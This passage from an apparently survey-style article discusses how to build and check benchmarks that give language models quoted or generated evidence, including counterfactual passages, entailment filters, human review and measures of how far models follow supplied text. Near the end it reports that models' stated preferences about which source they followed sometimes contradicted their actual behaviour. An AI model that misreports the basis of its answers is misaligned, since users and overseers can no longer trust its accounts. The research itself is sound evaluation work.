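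Even this much checking missed some errors. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, had a model split each of 200 questions from the set into separate requirements and look for evidence for each requirement. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 10 of the 200 questions. One question assumed that the author of an article about *The Little Mermaid* had won an architecture medal, but the medallist was a different person with the same name. The true error rate may be above 5%, since people reviewed only the cases that the model had flagged.

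The labels can also miss supporting documents, because nobody can read 100,000 pages for every question. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the labelled supporting documents from the collection and let six models search the rest. The models answered 6.2% of the questions on average, so the remaining pages probably contained little overlooked evidence. This support is only indirect, because the same models answered 26.1% with no search at all. The irrelevant pages evidently led them away from answers they already knew, and may have hidden the benefit of any useful page that remained.

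A builder can reduce the search model's influence by starting from a collection assembled for another purpose, but loses far more questions this way. In *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for support for the same 830 questions in a collection of 553 million web documents that Nvidia had released for training language models. They kept only the 57 questions for which an automatic check, a separate AI agent and human reviewers all agreed that the collection supported every clue. Obscure questions with several clues are an extreme case, so a builder with simpler questions should expect to keep more.

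### Changing pages and copyright

A web page can change after the builder has checked it. The author's web page that listed seven publications may list nine a year later, and a reader that counts them correctly will be marked wrong. Saving a copy prevents this, and Chen and colleagues did so for every document. Ma and colleagues asked their model to record the address of the exact Wikipedia revision where possible. *CORE* (2026) uses another set of BrowseComp questions, with evidence tied to a snapshot of the whole English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. That set has only 232 questions, perhaps partly because many obscure facts never appear on Wikipedia.

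Saved copies lose some of what made the originals realistic. The BrowseComp-Plus pages, for example, came without working links between them. *BCP-Link* later recovered 63,371 links and put them back into the text to test whether models follow links to find evidence. Saved copies can also go out of date. A model with newer training data may then give an answer that is correct today but wrong according to the saved page, so the question should state a date.

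Other researchers can repeat the test only if they can get the saved documents too. Chen and colleagues put the full text of their collection online for anyone to download. They judge the legal risk minimal because the pages were publicly accessible and BrowseComp has a permissive licence. But BrowseComp's licence covers the questions, not the web pages, and a page that anyone can read may still be under copyright.

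Other collections have stricter terms. Factiverse's *BEACON derived indexes*, a set of search files for fact-checking research, includes material from a health misinformation collection whose documents may be shared only as identifiers. Publishing identifiers or web addresses avoids redistributing the text, but then every user has to fetch the pages again and may get a different version or none. Wikipedia largely avoids this problem because it keeps old revisions and its licence allows reuse with attribution. Short quotations from other sites are usually less risky than full copies, although the rules differ between countries.

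### Choosing between quoting and composing

Quoting is most useful when the benchmark is meant to show how a model handles real sources. The builder then wants the indirect wording and irrelevant detail, and can accept losing some questions. Composing gives more control, so it suits experiments that need notes of the same length and directness for every question. It also suits experiments that must keep every question so that their results can be compared with earlier results on the full set.

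A benchmark can also combine the two methods. The builder tries quotation first, allows the search model to return "insufficient", and sends questions without a quotable source to a person or a writer model. The builder should record each document's origin and report scores separately by origin, because the questions without a source are likely to differ from the rest. They may be more obscure, or they may have answers that few people bother to write down, such as that nothing in particular happens when you smash a mirror.

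## Generating evidence and checking the result

Researchers sometimes have to generate evidence because no human-written documents are available. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge if an AI product complies with the European Union's AI Act. Such judgments rest mainly on the technical documentation that a provider gives its assessor, and almost none of it is public, perhaps because it is confidential or legally privileged. Paying experts to write new documentation would have cost too much, so the team had a model write it.

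Other builders generate evidence to control what it contains. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) studies how search agents, models that run several searches before answering, react to bad search results. Such results are rare in benchmark collections, and the failures they cause are hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore replaced the search engine with a model that wrote a new page for each query, and set how often a page would be false, irrelevant or disreputable. The model wrote about 809,000 pages in roughly a week on eight processors, far faster than the annotators of BrowseComp-Plus could check real ones.

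Control matters most when the evidence has to support a false answer, because real sources rarely do so in a usable form.

### ConflictQA step by step

The PopQA experiment in which models reread their own passages was one step in building a dataset called ConflictQA. Xie and colleagues made it to find out what a model does with a document that contradicts its memory. They also used StrategyQA, a set of 2,290 true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning. They repeated the following procedure for each of eight models:

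1. The model answers a question closed-book and writes background information to support its answer. If it declines to answer or uses the wrong format, the question drops out.
2. The team changes the answer. If the model got a PopQA question right, they substitute another entity of the same kind, such as a different capital. If the model got it wrong, they substitute the true answer. For StrategyQA they swap true and false.
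3. ChatGPT writes a passage that supports the changed answer.
4. An entailment model tests whether each passage supports its answer. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement.
5. The model rereads its own passage, and the question drops out if its answer changes.

Because of the second step, only some of the opposing passages are counterfactual. When the model was wrong, ChatGPT was arguing for the truth.

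The filters removed many questions:

| PopQA questions left | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| Model answers in the right format | 12,435 | 14,194 | 14,219 |
| Its own passage supports its answer | 9,359 | 11,776 | 9,177 |
| It gives the same answer after reading that passage | 8,920 | 11,437 | 7,624 |
| The opposing passage supports the changed answer | 7,949 | 9,544 | 3,787 |

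About a quarter of ChatGPT's background passages did not support the answer it had given. After filtering, 56% of the questions remained for ChatGPT and 27% for Vicuna-33B. Each model has its own set of questions, so a difference between two models' results may come partly from the questions.

Earlier researchers had used the simpler method of replacing a name wherever it appeared in a text. This can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues found that models often answered from memory when given such text, but usually followed the more coherent passages that ChatGPT wrote.

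The filters still let faulty items through. The team read 50 cases in which a model answered from memory instead of following a generated passage. They traced 34 of them to ambiguous passages, leading questions, or changed answers that contradict common sense.

### False answers to science questions

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested all their models on one set of documents. They started from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, which come without documents. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs supporting it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, GPT-4o wrote that wood is magnetic, citing centuries of scientific observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

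The documents went through two automatic checks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each document supported the chosen option and no other. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's more than 95% of the time, which shows that the cheaper model could replace the more expensive one, but doesn't show that either model's verdicts were correct. GPT-4o had also written the documents, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

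Second, a program checked that every word of the chosen option appeared in the document. In a pilot study, human judgments agreed almost perfectly with this test, but it would still accept a document that contradicts the option, such as one stating that wood is *not* magnetic. Only 68.9% of the documents passed a stricter version that required the exact phrase, probably in part because it also rejects accurate paraphrases. The main result held for the documents that passed.

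GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a document. With the false documents, it chose the option that the document supported only 47.5% of the time, although its instructions were to use only the document. People scored 95% on a sample of the same task, which shows that the documents were clear enough to lead a careful reader to the intended option.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, set up a similar conflict in medicine, with counterfactual evidence from randomised controlled trials.

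### Compliance documents that nobody could obtain

For AIReg-Bench, the model gpt-4.1-mini wrote documentation in three stages. It first described fictional AI systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. It then planned whether and how each system would breach the AI Act, taking one article at a time. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of technical documentation based on each plan, producing 120 excerpts in total.

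Three legal experts rated each excerpt's plausibility from 1 to 5, considering whether it was realistic and consistent, and whether a large company might really hand it to an assessor. The experts were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers. The median rating was 4, which is encouraging, but the median doesn't show how implausible the worst excerpts were. The experts also had no real documentation to rate alongside the generated text, so they were comparing the excerpts with their idea of such a document.

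The same experts judged whether each system complied with the law, and their scores suggest that the excerpts did not always follow the writer model's plans. The plans steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a breach, yet only 39% of the experts' 360 scores were in the bottom two of the five grades (compliance unlikely), and 43% were in the top two. Some planned breaches may have been missing or unclear in the text, and the experts may not have considered others to be breaches. Marino and colleagues used the experts' median scores as the reference answers, so these excerpts did not corrupt the benchmark. Using the plans as the answer key would have marked some correct answers wrong.

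### Entailment tests and retries

An entailment test takes very little compute, so it can run on every document. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used one to check short pieces of evidence that ChatGPT wrote to support changed answers. Direct evidence restated the changed answer in other words, and indirect evidence added details about the subject. Direct evidence had to entail the changed answer and be entailed by it. Indirect evidence had to entail the changed answer without also supporting the model's original one. If a text failed, ChatGPT tried again up to five times, and the team dropped the question if every attempt failed.

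Dropping questions that lacked usable evidence made GPT-4 look slightly more responsive to evidence than it was. GPT-4 had usable direct evidence for 1,171 questions from Natural Questions, but usable indirect evidence for only 1,108. The published percentages imply that it had kept its own answer despite the direct evidence on 45 of the 63 questions lost (71%), compared with 49% of the remaining questions.

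Li and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held its original answer. They asked every question in seven different wordings and grouped the matching answers. If *nᵢ* is the number of answers in group *i*, the strength of the memory is

S = Σ (nᵢ/7) · log(nᵢ/7)

The score is 0 when all seven answers agree and becomes more negative as they disagree more. With natural logarithms, a split of five to two gives about −0.60. Models that had memorized an answer more strongly were more likely to keep it when the evidence contradicted it. Benchmark builders who drop questions should therefore check whether they dropped the ones whose answers the reader model had memorized most strongly.

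Retries also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad passages, and the writer produces only bad passages for a question, the chance that it accepts at least one in five attempts is about 5%. Xie and colleagues found their entailment model 99% accurate on 200 examples checked by hand. However, Li and colleagues warn that such a model is itself a language model, so its memory may bias it when a passage contradicts what it learned.

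Even a perfect entailment test does not check whether a passage is true, which is why the false passage about Martin Ransohoff passed. A passage whose main claim is right can also contain wrong details. ChatGPT's opposing passage, which correctly credits Otto Preminger with producing *The Cardinal*, adds that the film grossed over $10 million, but the passage would have passed the test with any other figure. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong, and a document written to support one of them would also pass.

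### Style and length

Li and colleagues varied only the style of the evidence and showed that two documents supporting the same answer can affect a model very differently. Each model chose among its original answer, the changed answer and "uncertain". The table shows how often GPT-4 kept its original answer on Natural Questions.

| Evidence for the changed answer | GPT-4 kept its original answer |
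|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 50.0% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases of the changed answer | 11.3% |
| Three sentences with added details | 39.9% |

The last row covers only the questions that had indirect evidence, a slightly smaller set for which one direct sentence gave 48.8%. Paraphrasing worked better than repetition or added detail, even though it adds no information. The effect depends on the model reading the evidence. Repetition did not help with ChatGPT, which kept its original answer 19.5% of the time after one sentence and 22.1% after three identical ones. Llama2-70B kept its original answer only about 3% of the time after a single sentence, so style could make little difference.

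Generated documents often restate their main claim several times, so if the builder does not control for this, the benchmark may be measuring the effect of repetition. The number of restatements should be similar across questions. If the test compares two kinds of document, the number should also be similar in both versions.

Length needs the same control. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages that disagreed, it tended to choose the answer in the longer one. In an extreme version of the test, they cut the passage that contradicted ChatGPT's memory down to its bare answer, and ChatGPT's rate of choosing that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the passage that agreed with its memory had almost no effect (42.7% before and 43.9% after). Short evidence is therefore at a disadvantage mainly when it doesn't match the model's memory.

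A program can match the word counts, which removes this difference. One document may still be easier to use than the other, for example if it states the answer in its first sentence while the other spreads it over the whole text.

### Human review

DeepStress is one of the few papers that measure how well a model follows instructions to write factual or false pages. The model, Gemma-4-31B, received supporting text from the original datasets for pages meant to be factual, and instructions to introduce severe errors for pages meant to be false.

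Three annotators checked the pages from 50 randomly chosen search calls, and at least two of them judged each page. They saw the agent's query, the generated page and the supporting text, and judged whether the page looked trustworthy and whether its claims were correct. The table reports their agreement as Cohen's κ, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

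| | Judgments matching the intended label | Agreement between annotators | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 96.4% | 93.8% | 0.86 |
| Factuality | 85.5% | 81.2% | 0.64 |

Nearly all the mistakes on factuality involved supposedly factual pages that were judged not factual. This was the result in 13 of the 69 judgments on such pages (19%). Only one of the 31 judgments on supposedly false pages was that the page was factual.

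Rousseau and colleagues suggest that some pages may have been only partly correct, which cannot be recorded in a yes-or-no judgment. Another possible reason is that the supporting text did not cover what some queries were about, so the writer filled the gaps from memory. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that supplying a source does not guarantee a correct document.

The effect of such errors depends on the questions. HotpotQA, one of the two datasets in the study, has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Even when every page was false, one version of GPT-5-mini answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, evidently from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, the models' accuracy fell almost to zero under the same condition. An accidental error in a page is therefore much more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one on BrowseComp-Plus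 than on HotpotQA.

Human review can catch problems that an entailment model misses, such as a passage that is technically sufficient but confusing. Reviewers are less reliable on facts outside their knowledge. The DeepStress annotators reported that some planted errors were obvious to anyone who knew the topic but plausible to other readers.

### Reading the raw text

A software fault can ruin the documents while the results still look sound. Ballı (2026) describes such a case from his own work in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. He was testing whether language models can tell a faithful answer from a wrong one written by another model. One of the judges, GLM, picked the faithful answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

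The 32-point gap seemed real, since it persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500 and Ballı had a plausible explanation in GLM's limited training on Turkish. He then ran a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the wrong answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

Then he read 20 of the items. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter replies had also limited DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). In the full set, 81% of the "wrong answers" began with a cut-off pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "of course", 12% were exact copies of the right answer, and the rest were other fragments. After he raised the limit and forbade introductory phrases, nearly 99% of the answers were valid and GLM scored 100%.

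Ballı calls this kind of error "disappearance", because the apparent effect disappeared when he fixed the fault. He contrasts it with "distortion", in which the effect is real but the fault changes its size or direction. The judges' preference for formatting was an example of distortion. DeepSeek compared the same answer with and without a bullet point. It chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, but 81% of the time when they had at least 16 words. The truncated answers would have suggested that DeepSeek preferred plain text, although it preferred bullets when the answers were longer.

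This study examined answers, but the same kind of software generates evidence documents, which can have the same faults. A truncated document would lower open-book accuracy, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the reader model does not use the evidence.

Ballı explains the difficulty using the software-testing term "test oracle", which means a mechanical way to decide whether an output is correct. Text that a model composes freely has no test oracle, because a program can't easily tell a short answer from a truncated one, but text altered by a fixed rule can be checked against the original. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original exposed all 20. A benchmark builder who needs only simple false documents may prefer to edit real ones by rule, although the result can be as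 incoherent as the sentence about London and the Washington Monument.

For generated text, Ballı recommends three checks before anyone calculates a result, repeated for every combination of writer model, language and prompt:

- Read 15 to 20 documents in full.
- Report their average length.
- Report how many are copies of the source, begin with a conversational phrase or contain fewer than three words. If these make up 10% or more, fix the fault or leave that group out.

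The number to read comes from a formula. If a share *p* of the documents is faulty, the chance of finding at least one reaches *C* when the number read is at least

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty document, a reviewer needs to read 13 documents if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. A reviewer who reads 20 will therefore notice a broken pipeline but can easily miss an occasional error.

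A program can also search every document for traces of the prompt. The DeepStress prompt lists some things to look for, including bold type, web links and requests for a more specific query. Other traces are in the tone and have no fixed wording. ChatGPT's passage about Néma, the supposed capital of the Kingdom of France, gives one reason after another why the city is the capital. It reads like an argument because the team had asked for support for the claim, whereas an encyclopedia would just state it.

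### An order for the checks

The order matters because a fault in an early step can invalidate the later ones. A builder can work through these steps:

| Step | Fault it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the reference answers against outside sources | Wrong or outdated answers, ambiguous questions | Everything the writer adds later |
| 2. Generate a small batch with each prompt and read 15–20 documents | Truncation, copied text, a misunderstood prompt | Faults in fewer than about one document in ten |
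| 3. Generate the rest and run a program for length, copies and prompt phrases | Isolated fragments, uneven length, leftover instructions | An argumentative tone, uneven directness |
| 4. Test whether each document supports its answer and no other, with a fixed number of retries | Missing or ambiguous support | False details, errors by the checker |
| 5. Look up names, dates and numbers in an outside source | Invented details | True statements that leave out something important |
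| 6. Have two people answer each question in a sample from the document alone | Confusing documents, gaps that the checker missed | Errors outside the reviewers' knowledge |
| 7. Compare the dropped questions with those kept, including closed-book accuracy | A set that has become easier or more familiar to the reader | Differences that nobody measured |

If a document is meant to be counterfactual, the builder confirms in step 5 that its main claim is false and that the claim isn't true of another person or place with the same name.

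### A document that passes every check

TruthfulQA includes a question about the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. A writer model given the answer could produce this invented passage: "Nauru, an island country in the Pacific, covers 8.1 square miles. It is the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile, since Monaco and Vatican City are both below that limit."

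The passage is true, supports only one answer, and has no trace of a prompt. Anyone could answer the question from it. But it states the conclusion that readers had to infer from the Wikipedia sentences Ma and colleagues quote, so it no longer tests that inference.

The checks favour such passages because a document that states the answer outright passes an entailment check most easily, and every retry is another chance to generate one. A strict filter would also have removed the many TriviaQA questions whose real documents were insufficient, leaving cleaner evidence than a search engine finds.

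DeepStress shows how much approved documents can differ from real ones. Its pages for BrowseComp-Plus questions were single paragraphs averaging 106 words, about a fiftieth of the average length of the benchmark's real documents. Its untrustworthy pages were easy to recognise because they were close to caricature. One, about the composer Debussy, opens with "OMG" and calls his orchestration scandalous. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that their documents may be cleaner and less varied than real search results.

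In another part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues had a model rewrite existing passages to support a different answer. Most reader models scored no lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals, and one, Command R, scored 88% on the rewritten passages and 81% on the originals. These passages began as human text, so documents that a model writes from scratch could differ more from human-written evidence. To measure that difference, a benchmark builder needs human-written evidence for at least some of the same questions.

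## Whether models read generated passages as they read retrieved ones

Researchers have used two methods to compare how models read generated and retrieved passages. Some give a model a generated passage and a retrieved one that disagree, and record which it follows. Others give it one kind of evidence at a time and measure how much the evidence changes its answers. Under the first method, models from 2023 showed a strong preference for generated passages. The second method is closer to how a benchmark works, and its results are more mixed.

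### Two passages that disagree

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, the researchers took the top passage that a search model found in Wikipedia, about 100 words long, and had a language model write a background passage from the question alone. They asked for a similar length, and the average lengths were within about 3% of each other.

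The reader first answered from each passage separately. The researchers kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct. Then they gave the reader both passages in random order. The table shows how often each model answered correctly on Natural Questions when it read passages it had written itself.

| Writer and reader | Only the generated passage was right | Only the retrieved passage was right |
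|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34% | 17.69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85% | 14.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.22% | 18.64% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77% | 21.51% |

Each model had answered all of these questions correctly when it saw only the right passage. Adding a wrong generated passage therefore eliminated more than four-fifths of GPT-4's correct answers, while adding a wrong retrieved one eliminated less than a tenth. The results on TriviaQA were similar, with 94.57% and 19.09% for GPT-4.

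One question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defensive line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. According to the retrieved passage, the British called it the "Hindenburg Line" and the other Allies adopted the name. This passage ends partway through a later sentence. The generated passage begins with the claim that the Allies called the line the "Westwall" during the First World War. It then dates the line's construction to 1936–1940, so a careful reader could tell something was wrong.

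The researchers summarised the preference in a score called DiffGR. If *g* is the share of answers that match the generated passage's answer and *r* the share that match the retrieved passage's answer, then

DiffGR = (g − r) / (g + r)

DiffGR is 1 if the reader always follows the generated passage, −1 if it always follows the retrieved one, and 0 if it follows both equally often. When only the retrieved passage is right, a perfect reader scores −1. On one set of such questions, GPT-4 gave the generated passage's answer 66.08% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 18.71% of the time. Its DiffGR was therefore 47.37/84.79, or 0.56. The other 15% of its answers matched neither passage and do not affect the score.

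### Whether the readers were echoing themselves

A model might follow its own generated passage only because the passage matches the answer it would give without one. To test this, the researchers asked each question closed-book, with no passage, and kept only the questions on which the closed-book answer differed from both the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer, and those two also differed from each other. For GPT-3.5, this left 457 of the 857 Natural Questions items on which only the retrieved passage was right. On these, the model gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% of the time and its closed-book answer 0.9% of the time. Its DiffGR was 0.68, compared with 0.66 before the filter.

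The preference therefore doesn't require a passage that repeats the model's closed-book answer, which counts against the simplest echo account. Memory could still have an effect, because the filter removed both questions on which memory favoured the generated passage and questions on which it favoured the retrieved one. Removing both kinds may have cancelled out, leaving the score about the same.

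The filter also relies on one closed-book answer per question. A model that names one person may be almost as likely to name another, which is why Li and colleagues asked each question in seven wordings. A passage's details can also match the model's memory even if its main answer differs. In the cases the filter kept, the closed-book answer was nearly always wrong too, since it differed from the correct answer in the retrieved passage. The filtered result therefore applies mainly to questions on which the model had no correct answer of its own to help it choose.

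As a second check, the next table gives DiffGR for passages by other writers, on the filtered questions where only the retrieved passage was right. A positive number means the reader followed the wrong, generated passage more often than the right one.

| Reader | Written by GPT-4 | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by Llama 2 13B | Written by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
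| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

All 16 scores are positive, so the preference extends to other models' writing. Even the 0.34 for GPT-4 reading Llama 2 13B means GPT-4 followed the wrong passage about twice as often as the right one. Three of the four readers had their highest score with their own passages, and the two Llama models had higher scores with each other's passages than with the GPT models' passages. But each pair of models has its own set of questions, so small differences between the scores may come from the questions.

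Poor search results don't explain the preference either. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with ones that people had labelled as containing the answer, Llama 2 7B's DiffGR fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. They ran this test only on Llama 2 7B.

### Similarity and completeness

The researchers then looked at two properties of the text. The first was its similarity to the question, which they measured partly by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They scored each passage by its most similar sentence. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, generated passages averaged 0.37 and retrieved ones 0.18.

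They sorted the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap. The preference for the generated passage tended to grow with the gap. This correlation doesn't establish that shared words cause the preference, because a sentence that repeats the question's words usually also states an answer outright, and that directness could be the cause. The researchers tried to separate the two by varying only the similarity, but found it hard to get a model to write a passage that answered the question with little similarity to it.

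The researchers compared three versions of the generated passage that varied in completeness. In one, the model wrote a complete passage of about the right length. In the other two, it wrote a longer passage that the researchers cut to length, at the end of a sentence in one version and in the middle of a sentence in the other. They kept only questions for which the three versions were about equally similar to the question. The table gives DiffGR against the retrieved passage.

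| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut in mid-sentence | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

A broken sentence made little difference, but losing the rest of the text often mattered a lot. The exception was GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where the researchers had only 181 questions. Benchmark writers could therefore generate a long article and cut a passage from it, as a search system would. This would probably reduce the advantage of generated text but not remove it, because the readers still preferred the cut passages to the retrieved ones.

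### The questions that a conflict test selects

The preference affects the score only when the two passages lead to different answers. For GPT-4, the test set contained 1,883 of the 12,367 questions from Natural Questions, or 15%. GPT-4's accuracy on all 1,883 works out at 61.5%. It would have scored 59.5% by always following the generated passage and 40.5% by always following the retrieved one. Its generated passages were right more often, so relying on them hurt its overall accuracy less than one would expect from the figure of 17.69%. Llama 2 7B's generated passages were right only about as often as its retrieved ones, and its combined accuracy of 46.5% was lower than if it had always followed either kind.

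The researchers' choice of questions also limits what a benchmark builder can conclude. They kept a question only if the reader took its answer from each passage when it was given that passage alone, so the preference appeared only when it was given both. Most benchmarks with generated evidence have no competing passage, so a DiffGR of 0.56 can't be used to estimate how many points generated evidence would add to an open-book score.

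### When a model rewrites human text

If models favored text because a machine wrote it, they should also choose a machine's paraphrase over the human original. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 1,000 passages from each of two sets of real search queries, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. When a human passage and a model's own paraphrase contained the same answer, the model chose its paraphrase between 41% and 59% of the time. Order mattered more, at least for GPT-3.5, which chose the first passage about two-thirds of the time.

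When the human passage was true and the model's own was false, GPT-3.5 gave the human passage's answer on 70% of the Natural Questions items. In the earlier experiment, it followed the correct retrieved passage only 15% of the time. The difference may come from how the false passages were made. Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced the right answer in an existing text, whereas in the earlier experiment a model wrote the whole passage around its mistake. A replaced answer may clash with the text around it, as in the sentence about London and the Washington Monument, and give the model a clue that the passage is false. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 picked the true passage 59% of the time even on questions it had failed in five closed-book attempts.

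The preference returned when the models wrote new passages from a question and its correct answer, a common way to generate evidence. In a sample of 100 passages, GPT-3.5 preferred the generated passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 70B did so 38% and 57% of the time. Both passages contained the same answer, so the only way to find out which one the model had used was to ask it, and models may report this inaccurately. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compared the sources models followed with the sources they called more credible when asked. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction from the model's behavior.

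In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) avoided self-reports by measuring accuracy with one form of evidence at a time. They gave four reader models the same Wikipedia pages in 14 forms. Each of the 2,391 questions came with five pages, at least one of which contained the answer. They also measured answer retention, the share of answer-bearing pages that still supported the answer after the change of form. The table shows results for some of the forms, in percentages.

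| Evidence | Answer retention | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | – | 40.0 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| Original pages | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Paraphrases by Gemma 3 27B | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Short summaries written for the question by Llama 3.3 70B | 95.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
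| Short extracts chosen by word matching | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 58.9 |

For Qwen 3.5 9B, the evidence gain was 41.3 points with the original pages and 41.2 with the Llama paraphrases. Readers didn't do better with paraphrases from their own model family. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly higher with the Llama paraphrases than with Gemma's, and Llama 3.1 8B scored the same with both. The summaries had less than 2% of the original text and were written to address the question, but no reader was much more accurate with them than with the originals. Accuracy depended mostly on whether the text still contained the answer. The exception was Mistral Nemo, which had trouble with the full set of pages and did better with some of the shorter forms.

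This makes it less likely that a benchmark becomes circular just because a model has rephrased its documents. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) tested a different task, rating how much sense odd sentences made in a given context, and also found that Phi and Llama showed little bias towards contexts they had written themselves.

The result from Ross and colleagues applies only to text rewritten from real pages. The questions were also simple ones that a single passage can answer. If the original page already states the answer plainly, a rewrite can't make the question much easier. A question like the one about Nauru, where the reader has to infer the answer from the quoted sentences, would be a harder test of whether rewriting removes the difficulty.

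Text that a model adds to a document can raise accuracy for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) added explanations to medical exam questions, one sentence at a time. The model that wrote the explanations saw the case description but not the question or the answer options. Gemma 3 27B scored 67.0% with the original text, 69.5% with its own explanations and 73.9% with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Its own explanations changed 5.9% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.4% from right to wrong. One model with a billion parameters gained 3.5 points when the researchers added only blank spaces.

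Yu, Heyman and colleagues tested whether such gains reflect real improvement by comparing them with what would happen if each change in the model's confidence had a random direction. Gemma 3 4B gained 9.3 points from GPT-5.4-mini's explanations, the largest increase in the medical test, but failed this comparison because it also lost more correct answers than it would have with random changes. A benchmark builder should therefore report the evidence gain along with how many wrong answers the generated documents correct and how many right answers they turn wrong.

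### Evidence from the open web

Rewritten Wikipedia pages are cleaner than much of what a search returns. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) compared artificial evidence with text from the open web. They studied context utilisation, or how far a supplied document moves a model's answer towards what the document says. Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs, covering 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources. For each claim, the team took the fact-checker's summary and up to four more passages found with Google and Bing. Two people judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

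Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position or were insufficient to settle the claim. The two artificial datasets used for comparison, ConflictQA and CounterFact, have no such passages. CounterFact fills templates with altered facts, for example stating that a citizen of Singapore is a citizen of Pakistan. Its evidence either repeats the false claim or gives the correct fact.

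The team converted all three datasets to the same task, in which a model answers "True", "False" or "None" to a claim, first without the evidence and then with it. Their score, called ACU for accumulated context usage, compares the probability of each answer before and after. If P₀ is the probability without the evidence and P₁ the probability with it, the change for answer *t* is

Δ(t) = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises or stays the same

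Δ(t) = (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls

The first line works like the normalised evidence gain, and the second divides a fall by the largest possible fall. ACU is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for the answers that the evidence should make less likely. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, the evidence refutes the claim, so "False" should become more likely and the other two answers less likely.

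| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Δ | Contribution to ACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| True | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The sum is 1.96, so ACU is 0.65. The example also shows a weakness of the score, because "None" contributed 0.50 even though its probability fell by only 0.05. It was already unlikely, so that small fall halved its probability. A negative ACU means the evidence moved the model away from the answer it supports, which the team calls context-repulsion.

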